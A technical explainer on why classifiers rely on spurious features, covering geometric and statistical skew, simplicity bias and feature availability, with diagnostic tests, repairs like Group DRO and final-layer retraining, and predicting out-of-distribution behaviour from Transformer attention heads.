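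Nagarajan and colleagues start their explanation with two features, the sum of the two channels and the difference between them. The sum is the whole image whatever the tint. The difference, blue minus green, is a copy of the image at 90% strength in a blue picture and a negative of that copy in a green one. A network that recognizes dogs from the difference is right on nearly all the training data but tends to be wrong on the green minority. The difference is therefore a spurious feature that correlates with the label, though nobody would see this by looking at the pictures. A network that reads only the blue channel uses the sum and the difference equally, and that channel is almost empty in a green picture.

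A similar experiment on MNIST is evidence against the explanation that the network failed simply because green images were unfamiliar. A network trained with most of each digit in one channel did badly when the digit was moved entirely to the other. A network trained with each digit divided equally between the channels did well on the same test, although neither network had been trained on digits confined to one channel.

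The argument about norms is looser for neural networks, because a network's margin has no agreed definition. "Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" instead measures how far the weights move from their starting values to fit the data. This distance grew with the size of the dataset for a simple network on MNIST, and for a ResNet on CIFAR10 trained at a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step). When the learning rate decreased during training, the distance levelled off. The paper attributes this to the schedule, which is reasonable, but most image networks are trained on a decreasing schedule, so the premise that the norm grows with the dataset is less secure for them than for linear classifiers.

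### Statistical skew

Geometric skew can't explain everything, because gradient descent puts weight on the ground even in the four-point dataset, where the max-margin classifier puts none there. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 2,048 such points for several values of $p$. The ground's share of the weight seemed to level off instead of falling to zero, and it was higher for larger $p$.

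It begins with the first step. When all the weights are zero, every example has the same loss, so gradient descent moves the weights along the average of $y\mathbf{x}$. For the shape, this average is 1. For the ground it is

$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$$

Suppose 45 cows stand on grass and 5 on sand, with the proportions reversed for camels. Then 90% of the animals are on their usual ground, so $p = 0.9$. If $B = 1$, the first training step adds 0.8 units of weight to the ground feature for every 1 it adds to the shape feature. The ground feature gains this weight because the majority outnumbers the minority, an effect called statistical skew. When $p = 0.5$, the two groups are the same size and the ground feature gains no weight from this effect.

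Later steps could in principle undo this. To see how quickly they do, take the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$, and steps so small that training becomes a continuous process with time $t$, which is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With $B = 1$, the weights then have an exact solution:

$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$$

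The left-hand sides are the margins of the majority and the minority. Both grow forever, but only logarithmically, because an example with a larger margin has a smaller loss and pulls less on the weights. For $p = 0.9$ the solution gives:

| $t$ | $w_{\text{inv}}$ | $w_{\text{sp}}$ | $w_{\text{sp}}/w_{\text{inv}}$ | Cows come out as camels when $x_{\text{sp}}$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 | −1.4 |
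| 17 | 2.47 | 0.99 | 0.40 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 | −5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.083 | −12.1 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 27.12 | 1.10 | 0.041 | −24.7 |

The weight on the ground rises to about 1.10, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and stays there. At that point each minority example has nine times the loss of a majority example, but there are nine times as many majority examples, so the two groups' contributions to this weight's gradient cancel. The classifier comes to rely less on the ground only because the weight on the shape keeps growing. At $t = 17$ the ratio of the ground weight to the shape weight is 0.40, as in the score $x_{\text{inv}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{sp}}$ used earlier to illustrate reliance. Neither that earlier classifier nor any in the table makes a mistake on its training points.

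The general result, Theorem 2, covers any easy-to-learn task whose dataset has no geometric skew, meaning that the invariant features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority. For large $t$, in the informal version,

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}}{\ln t}\right) \le \frac{w_{\text{sp}}(t)\,B}{|\mathbf{w}_{\text{inv}}(t)\cdot \mathbf{x}_{\text{inv}}|} \le O\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}\right)$$

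The middle term is the background's contribution to the score divided by the contribution of the invariant features. The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ mean "at least" and "at most", up to constant factors. At $p = 0.9$ the numerators are about 0.38 and 2.20, and at $p = 0.5$ both are zero. The constants are unstated, so these numbers don't predict the ratio in a particular model, but they show that the ratio falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger. Nagarajan and colleagues also analyse the four points under logistic loss, which practitioners use more often, and find that the ratio decays at the same rate.

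A quantity that falls like $1/\ln t$ halves only when training goes from $t$ to $t^2$, as the last three rows of the table show. If a run takes one day to reach $t = 1{,}000$, it needs nearly three years at the same speed to reach a million, and about 2.7 million years to reach a trillion. The paper's own run on the four points, with a learning rate of 0.001, had reached only about $t = 256$ after 4,000 passes through the data, which explains why the spurious share seemed to have stopped falling.

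### Isolating statistical skew by duplication

Most real datasets have both skews, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which one is responsible. Nagarajan and colleagues separated them by duplicating examples. The max-margin classifier depends on which points are in the dataset but not on how often each one occurs, so duplicates change the proportions without changing the geometry.

The MNIST experiment used each of 30,000 images twice, once with a second channel that agreed with the label and once with one that disagreed. This gave a control dataset of 60,000 images with neither skew. Adding copies from the majority group until it outnumbered the minority 10 to 1 gave a skewed dataset of 330,000 images. A simple network was trained on each dataset, then tested with the strength of the spurious channel changed and its correlation reversed. The network trained on the skewed data lost more accuracy.

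A model trained on the larger dataset for the same number of passes also takes more training steps. The extra steps probably don't explain the result, since the theorem implies that they should reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

The CIFAR10 version paired each of 5,000 photographs with all ten line patterns, then added copies of the images whose pattern matched their class. The paper gives the resulting ratio as 10 to 1, though its counts work out at about 9 to 1. Again, the ResNet trained on the skewed data was less robust. But the control network wasn't completely robust either, even though its data had neither kind of skew. The paper suggests that other causes specific to how neural networks learn may be responsible. The experiment therefore shows that statistical skew makes a ResNet rely more on the line patterns, but that removing both skews doesn't eliminate this reliance.

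Another experiment applied the same idea to the obesity records, using two datasets of 500 people in which duplicates raised the majority to 75% in one and 85% in the other. A linear classifier still put weight on public transport after 10,000 training passes, far more than it needed to fit the data. The weight's share fell more slowly in the 85% dataset.

### What the proofs leave open

Both theorems concern linear classifiers. The experiments suggest that the same causes operate in networks, but a network also learns its own features, which a linear classifier on fixed features can't do.

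The argument for geometric skew assumes that the norm grows with sample size, but doesn't explain why. Nagarajan and colleagues found this growth in every dataset they tried with linear classifiers. If a small sample of a dataset were as hard to fit as a large one, the dataset would have little geometric skew, even if its groups were very unequal in size. Group sizes alone don't determine the norms, so an investigator should measure the norms before blaming geometric skew.

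The theorems also don't cover the usual case of finite training on data with both skews. One describes the max-margin classifier, which is the limit of infinite training, and the other describes finite training on data without geometric skew. The paper gives no bound for how the two effects combine, so it doesn't establish that gradient descent stopped early relies on the spurious feature as the max-margin classifier does.

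The skews have been shown to be necessary for failure only in easy-to-learn tasks. The upper bound in Theorem 1 is zero when $r = 1$, and the one in Theorem 2 is zero when $p = 0.5$, so a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on these tasks doesn't rely on the spurious feature when there is no skew. In other tasks, a model can fail in any of the ways the five constraints exclude. Lynch, Kaddour and Silva, in *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, found that classifiers still did worse out of distribution after they had removed every source of spurious correlation they could think of.

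Nearly all the spurious features in these experiments are also artificial, because measuring the norms requires removing the feature and refitting the model. This is easy with a coloured line but hard with the background of a natural photograph.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) deals with spurious features that have many dimensions, such as a whole background, where the earlier theorems allow only one number. It studies regression, and finds that reliance depends on the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights) and on the covariance of the data. If $c$ is the core feature and $s$ the spurious one, an important quantity is the Schur complement,

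$$\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{cs}$$

This is the variation in the spurious feature that the core feature can't linearly predict. If both features are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, it is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. If they have many dimensions, it is a matrix, and its smallest eigenvalue (the remaining variance in the direction where that variance is smallest) measures how strong the correlation is. The largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{ss}$ measures how simple the spurious feature is. For a background that is $+B$ and $-B$ equally often, that eigenvalue is $B^2$, so the feature's size matters here too.

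*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies features that the network has to learn for itself. In an XOR task, the label depends on whether two binary inputs are equal, so neither input is useful alone and no linear rule works. The paper adds a spurious feature that a linear rule can use, and follows a small two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. The spurious feature competes with the XOR signal and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. In the linear four-point task with no minority group, by contrast, the max-margin classifier divides its weight equally between the two features.

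That failure is more serious, because a network that has never developed the invariant feature can't use it when the shortcut breaks. But the task is not easy to learn in the sense of the five constraints, because the invariant feature needs a nonlinear rule and the spurious one doesn't. The result therefore extends the simplicity explanation to networks that learn features, but does not change the account of the two skews.

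Both of these works explain why ordinary training goes wrong. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method that compares several training environments can run into a different obstacle. The paper constructs problems in which a single direction in the data is invariant, and a reasonable number of examples is enough to identify it by trying every possibility. That search takes far too long in practice, and any fast algorithm that found the direction would contradict an assumption about how hard a related problem is.

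The barrier holds only if that assumption is true, and only for the hardest problems of this type. In better-behaved cases, Zhou and colleagues calculate how much data is needed. When the shifts between environments come from the label, the number of examples required from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data, $k$ the number that are invariant, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments, and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the environments differ. If the environments differ half as much, the method needs four times as many examples from each. Photographs from two countries where nearly all cows stand on grass would have a small $\gamma$, and collecting more of them would be a slow way to find out that the grass doesn't matter.

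## Telling the causes apart and checking the diagnosis by repair

Suppose an edit test has confirmed that a bird classifier relies on the background. Either skew could be the cause, as could several other things, and a repair for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, giving mismatched photographs more weight counters statistical skew, but it can't make a half-hidden bird easier to recognize. An investigator therefore needs a measurement for each cause. Most of these measurements train a second model on altered data, then use the same edited pairs to compare how much the two models rely on the background. Finding one cause doesn't rule out the others, because several can operate at once.

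### Does the invariant feature predict the label?

The simplest check is to remove the spurious feature from the training and test inputs, train a new model and see how well it does. The usual dataset for this is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, put the birds on plain grey. A network trained and tested on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 95.5%. The bird alone is nearly enough to determine the label, so a noisy invariant feature can't explain much of the failure on this dataset.

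If the new model does badly, some reliance on the spurious feature may be the best policy on the training data. Suppose the animal's shape gives the right label 90% of the time and the ground 95% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the ground is right 68% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows the ground. A model that used only the shape would be more reliable elsewhere, but its accuracy would be 90%. Reweighting the groups could not raise that accuracy, though better photographs might.

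A low score can also mean that the model or dataset is too small, or that some labels are wrong. Before attributing the low score to the feature, the investigator should check whether accuracy keeps rising with more data, and whether people who see only the animal agree with the labels.

### Simplicity bias

Even if the invariant feature predicts every label, training may ignore it because the spurious feature is easier to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. One piece is enough when positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative ones on the other, but it takes four when the two classes alternate in five bands.

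In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features, each of which predicted every label on its own. To see which features a network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label but keeps its overall distribution. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 complex features together left the scores essentially unchanged. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features weren't too hard to learn.

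The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy using the vehicles.

In these experiments the digit and the vehicle always agreed, so nothing in the data made the digit the wrong choice. But Shah and colleagues also saw networks prefer a simple feature when it was less accurate. The simple feature was right only 95% of the time, and the seven-band features alongside it were always right. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%, so they lost about 5 points even in-distribution by ignoring the better features.

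Simplicity bias differs from geometric skew. With geometric skew, using the background gives the classifier a wider margin than using the invariant feature alone. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks relied on a single feature even though using all of them would have given a wider margin. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

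To test for simplicity bias, the investigator can train a separate model on each feature alone. The bias is a plausible cause if a small or nearly linear model can learn the spurious feature but the invariant one needs a larger model or many more training steps. Shuffling the invariant feature then shows whether the original network ignores it completely.

Two common remedies are combining several independently trained networks and adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to cause errors, but in these experiments the resulting models still ignored every complex feature. Training on examples that contradict the shortcut seems to work better. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on similar two-part images. The networks used only the digit when it always agreed with the label, but they learned the other half well when the digit disagreed with the label in just 1% of the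 training images.

### Feature availability

A spurious feature can also have too much influence just because it is large or vivid. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. In their synthetic data, each example has a core value $z_c$ and a shortcut value $z_s$, and the model receives

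$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1 in 100 dimensions. Increasing $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

When the core and shortcut values are correlated, even the best classifier may use the shortcut a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract this amount:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

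Reliance here means how closely the answers follow the shortcut's sign minus how closely they follow the core feature's sign. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large, they relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the larger feature. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding one nonlinear hidden layer produced it.

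In their theory, which approximates a very wide network with one hidden layer, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's size and $\mu$ is its average value in the positive class. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, $\mu$ is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the weaker feature has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation assumes little variation within each class, so this threshold shouldn't be expected to hold in practice. In the same theory, linear networks have no availability bias, although linear classifiers are still vulnerable to both skews.

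The effect also appears in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it relied more on the circle when the circle covered more pixels. In Waterbirds photographs, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched photographs fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

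These manipulations suggest a test for other datasets. The spurious feature is made smaller or duller in the training images, with its correlation with the label unchanged, and the model is retrained. If the model then relies on the feature less, availability was part of the cause. Measuring availability without changing the data is harder. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rose with the correlation between shortcut and label, so the measure isn't independent of predictivity. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

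### Separating the two skews

Copying minority examples and discarding majority examples both make the groups equal in size. Copying changes only the statistical skew, as in the earlier duplication experiment. Discarding should remove most of both skews, because two groups of the same size usually need similar weight norms to fit. If copying reduces reliance as much as discarding does, statistical skew is the more likely cause. If only discarding helps, geometric skew is more likely.

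The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 photographs, so cutting every group to that size leaves only 224. A fair control is a model trained on 224 photographs chosen at random in the original proportions. If the groups are balanced by copying photographs instead, the network may memorize the copies, which would make copying look ineffective for a reason unrelated to geometry.

The norms themselves can be measured at the final layer. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the final layer is a linear classifier on fixed features, which is the case the theorems cover. The investigator would:

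1. Replace the background with grey in every training photograph and record the activations that enter the final layer.
2. Find the smallest weights that classify the minority group with a margin of at least 1.
3. Do the same for the whole dataset and for several random subsets of the minority group's size.

If the minority group's norm is far below the whole dataset's, there is a geometric skew. The random subsets show whether this comes from the group's size or from its examples being unusually easy. The theorems also assume that the bird and background enter the classifier separately. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a Waterbirds photograph is roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the assumption may be close enough for Waterbirds.

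Training for longer is a much weaker test. Reliance should keep falling if the only skew is statistical, and level off above zero if there is a geometric skew. But the fall is very slow, as the four-point example showed, so the two cases are hard to tell apart in a run of ordinary length. A decreasing learning rate could also make reliance level off with either skew.

### Three repairs and what their success implies

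A repair tests a diagnosis because it removes some possible causes and leaves others in place. Group reweighting, the simplest, gives each of the $G$ groups the same total weight in the loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Under this weighting, a photograph from the smallest group in Waterbirds counts about 62 times as much as one from the largest. The weighting removes the statistical skew, but *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) notes that it has a limited effect on geometric skew. Extra weight, like extra copies, leaves the geometry unchanged. Correcting geometric skew requires new minority examples, which researchers often synthesize, for instance by swapping features between existing examples.

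Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Group DRO keeps shifting weight during training towards the group with the highest loss. The weights respond to a group's difficulty as well as its size, so success with Group DRO doesn't identify which skew was responsible. Regularization is important because the method does little for a network that fits every training example, where the loss is close to zero in every group.

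Final-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, replaces only the final layer of a network trained in the ordinary way. They fit the new layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, using logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

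The table shows their comparison on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs where the task is to tell whether someone is blond. The spurious feature there is gender, and blond men make up only 1% of the data. The average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds: worst group (%) | Waterbirds: average (%) | CelebA: worst group (%) | CelebA: average (%) |
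|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Majority examples discarded | 89.1 | not given | 85.6 | not given |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Final-layer retraining | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Discarding examples raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points on Waterbirds, even though it left very little data. This is good evidence that the unequal groups caused much of the failure, but it doesn't show which skew was responsible, because discarding examples reduces both. Average accuracy fell under Group DRO and final-layer retraining, as we would expect if the models had stopped using the background, which usually matched the label.

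In the same 2022 paper, Kirichenko and colleagues raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 65.9% to 74.7% by retraining the final layer on groups defined by negation words. The same repair lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI in the earlier UNMASK experiments, where the groups came from many shortcuts, so success against one known shortcut doesn't guarantee success against several.

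### What else could explain a recovery

If worst-group accuracy recovers when only the final layer changes, the natural conclusion is that the network already represented the invariant feature and gave it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues have direct evidence for this on Waterbirds. They trained networks on versions of the data in which the background matched the bird at different rates, then tested each network on ordinary photographs and on the same kinds of birds against grey:

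| Training data | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without any mismatched photographs misclassified most of its worst group. But it recognized birds almost perfectly when the background was removed, so it evidently had the information it needed.

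That information may have come from pretraining. These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have been able to recognize birds before they saw any Waterbirds data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that a network without such pretraining was less affected by the core feature. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results with networks trained from scratch on the two-part images, so pretraining isn't the whole explanation. A new final layer could still classify the neglected half of the image, though some of those networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. The exception was the hardest case, where the shortcut was a digit that always agreed with the label and the neglected half showed a car or truck.

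A new final layer could also learn the task from the balanced data using features that training did little to create. A linear classifier can sometimes use even the features of a network with random weights. To check for this, the investigator should also train a final layer on an untrained network and on a pretrained network that was never trained on the task, then compare the results.

The improvement might also come from a change in how often the model gives each answer. About 77% of the Waterbirds training photographs show landbirds, and making the groups equal in size removes both this imbalance and the correlation between class and background. A control can balance the two classes but keep the background correlation. If it produces the same improvement, the class imbalance was the problem.

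Finally, the retrained layer may rely on a different shortcut that happens to work on the balanced data. The only way to find out is to repeat the edit tests on the repaired model, testing other features as well as the original candidate.

Partial recoveries are harder to interpret. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify objects by texture. When texture and shape conflicted, the network that Kirichenko and colleagues tested followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on those images followed shape 81.4% of the time. The original network clearly represented some information about shape, but retraining the final layer didn't make it rely mainly on shape.

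Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, offer a more systematic way to separate poor features from a poor final layer. They split the error in a new domain into four parts:

$$e_{\text{test}} = e_{\text{train}} + (e_{\text{best}} - e_{\text{train}}) + (e_{\text{common}} - e_{\text{best}}) + (e_{\text{test}} - e_{\text{common}})$$

The first term is the error in the training domains. To get the other terms, the investigator freezes the network's features and fits two new final layers, one to the new domain alone and one to the old and new domains together. Their errors in the new domain are $e_{\text{best}}$ and $e_{\text{common}}$. If $e_{\text{best}}$ is high, the features are inadequate. If only the last term is large, which is the original network's error in the new domain minus $e_{\text{common}}$, a good final layer exists but training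 didn't find it.

On a coloured version of MNIST, networks usually misclassified over 80% of the images from new domains, although a final layer fitted to those domains could separate the classes almost perfectly. By contrast, on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, the largest part of the error in a new hospital came from the features for the models that did well. Galstyan and colleagues got a test error of 7.7% with fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 28.7% for a different network trained from scratch. The best common final layer for the fixed features had an error of about 6.2%, so better weights could have removed only about 1.5 points. The method needs labelled examples from the new domain, so it can explain a failure there but can't predict one.

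### What the two skews don't explain

Nagarajan and colleagues' theorems show that the skews explain why a linear classifier relies on spurious features in easy-to-learn tasks, but they expect other kinds of failure in real tasks. Lynch and colleagues tested whether careful augmentation and class balancing would close the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A gap remained, even though they had removed every correlation between interpretable factors that they could think of.

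This could mean that some correlations involve properties nobody can name, like the difference between colour channels in the tinted cats and dogs. It could also mean that unfamiliar inputs are hard even without shortcuts. The Waterbirds results give some support to the second explanation. The network trained only on grey backgrounds couldn't have learned any link between background and bird, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary photographs was 75.2%, about the same as the 73.8% of the network trained on the usual correlation. So low worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show that a model learned a spurious correlation.

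Balancing can also fail while correlations are still present. *Spawrious* (2023) studies two types of spurious correlation that still harm generalization even when the classes are perfectly balanced among the groups.

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) interprets existing repair algorithms as ways to address the two skews and tests them on several image datasets. It found that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations in the data. For example, if backgrounds are labeled only "land" or "water", the groups could be equal in size while most landbirds on land are in forests and most waterbirds on land are on beaches. A model could then rely on trees and still have good worst-group accuracy.

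Even when a method trains without group labels, people still choose between versions of the model by their accuracy on a validation set. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the choice of validation set builds in unrealistic assumptions about how conditions will change. A repair that seems to need no knowledge of the shortcut may therefore depend on that knowledge through the validation set.

The benchmarks also make repair look easier than it is. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) points out that they lack the mislabelled examples and multiple shortcuts found in real data, and shows experimentally that results on them don't reflect how well the methods work in more realistic conditions. Averages over new data can hide failures too. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also do better out-of-distribution, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization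 Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies coherent subsets of out-of-distribution data where this pattern doesn't hold. A repair is worth checking on subsets that weren't used to design it.

### From symptom to repair

The labels and the invariant feature are worth checking first because problems with them limit what any other repair can achieve. Final-layer retraining is a good next step because it takes little compute and shows whether the rest of the network needs to change. In the table, "theory alone" means the test follows from the theorems on linear classifiers but lacks direct experimental support as a diagnosis for neural networks.

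| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Repair | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained without the spurious feature makes many errors | The invariant feature only partly predicts the label, or labels are wrong | Accuracy stays low with more data and a larger model; people recheck the labels | Better inputs or labels | Theory, and the experiment on choosing search algorithms |
| Reliance falls when copies make the groups equal | Statistical skew | Add majority copies to a balanced dataset and see whether reliance rises | Group reweighting | Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10 |
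| Reliance falls very slowly as training continues | Statistical skew | Reliance falls faster with equal groups | Group reweighting | Theory alone |
| Discarding majority examples helps but copying minority ones doesn't | Geometric skew | The minority group needs a much smaller norm than the whole dataset | New or synthetic minority examples | Theory alone |
| Shuffling the invariant feature changes nothing, though it predicts the label | Simplicity bias | A smaller model can learn the spurious feature but not the invariant one | Examples that contradict the spurious feature | Experiments on synthetic data and two-part images |
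| Reliance depends on the size or colour of the spurious feature | High availability | Change the size or colour, keep the correlation and retrain | Crop, shrink or mute the spurious feature | Experiments on synthetic data and Waterbirds |
| Worst-group accuracy recovers when only the final layer changes | The invariant feature was represented but underweighted | Less recovery with an untrained network or with balanced classes alone | Final-layer retraining | Experiments on images and text |
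| Retraining the final layer doesn't help | The invariant feature is missing, or a linear layer can't read it | Try a nonlinear probe on balanced data | Better pretraining, or retraining the whole network on more varied data | Experiments on two-part images |
| A gap remains after every labelled factor is balanced | An unlabelled correlation, or unfamiliar inputs | Search for new candidates and edit them | Depends on what the search finds | Experiments show the gap but not its cause |

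## Predicting which unseen inputs will fail

Repairing a model tests a diagnosis, but it starts from a failure already observed. A stricter test is to use the claim about what the model relies on to predict its answers on untried inputs. For example, the earlier classifier with the score $x_{\text{inv}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{sp}}$ gives the same answers in training as one that uses only $x_{\text{inv}}$, but a single new input with $x_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $x_{\text{sp}} = -3$ would tell them apart.

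Lee and colleagues want interpretability research in general to meet this standard. They argue that a claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable (a test could prove it wrong), reproducible (it holds up on other runs and on altered inputs) and predictive, and they regard successful prediction as the strongest form of evaluation. The prediction also has to distinguish between competing accounts of the model. If two accounts both imply that the model will do badly on translated questions, bad results on those questions don't favour either account.

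They rate four families of methods against these requirements: sparse autoencoders, probes, attention patterns, and concept bottleneck models, which route a network's predictions through concepts named by an expert. They judge that none meets all three requirements and that attention patterns meet none. Their rating of attention patterns looks too harsh, because one experiment used these patterns to predict how models would treat unfamiliar inputs.

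### Same accuracy, different rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the equal-count rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so only new strings could show which rule a model had learned:

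| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | First-symbol rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | valid | valid | valid | Training |
| `((()` | invalid | invalid | valid | Training |
| `)))(` | invalid | invalid | invalid | Training |
| `())(` | valid | invalid | valid | New strings |
| `)()(` | valid | invalid | invalid | New strings |

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar type. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal counts but broken nesting, and scored the answers by the nested rule. A model that only counts gets 0% on this test, and one that checks the nesting gets 100%. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%, including three that scored 100%. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could move a model's score by more than 90 points.

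A third cluster, of 18 models, scored about 55%. These models classified a new string as valid if its first symbol was an opening bracket, and about 55% of the new strings start with a closing bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid familiar strings. All 18 models had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights.

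Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to override it only on familiar strings. In support of this, many other one-layer models had the same 55% score at some point during training and later lost it. They didn't locate the leftover part inside the networks, so this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, part of a model can have no detectable effect on any in-distribution test and still determine the model's answers on out-of-distribution inputs.

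### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

An attention head is a part of a Transformer that gives each earlier position in the input a weight, which controls how much information the head takes from that position. Li and colleagues looked at these weights at the end-of-string marker, where the model produces its answer. They marked every position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In `())(`, for example, they would mark only the third position. A string with any marked position breaks the nested rule.

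A head counted as hierarchical if, on at least 80% of the relevant strings, some threshold on its weights separated the marked positions from the unmarked ones. Violation-detecting heads always give the marked positions more weight. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last position is itself marked, and otherwise give the unmarked positions more weight. Of the models with hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both.

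Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings followed the nested rule on new ones, as predicted. A model counted as following the rule if it scored above 50%. But 32% of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so its absence was much less informative. No one-layer model had such a head or learned the nested rule.

In a stricter test, Li and colleagues fitted predictors on some of the models and tried them on the rest. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for distinguishing nested models from the rest (0.5 is guessing):

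| Predictor | Held-out models chosen at random | Held-out models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For new models trained with familiar settings, the settings therefore predicted the model's rule better than its internals did. Looking inside helped when the combination of depth and weight decay was new. Even then, general statistics unrelated to nesting, such as the largest attention weight, predicted the rule as well as the hierarchical heads did. But using these statistics required a predictor trained on models whose rule was already known, whereas the idea of looking for hierarchical heads came from what the nested rule requires.

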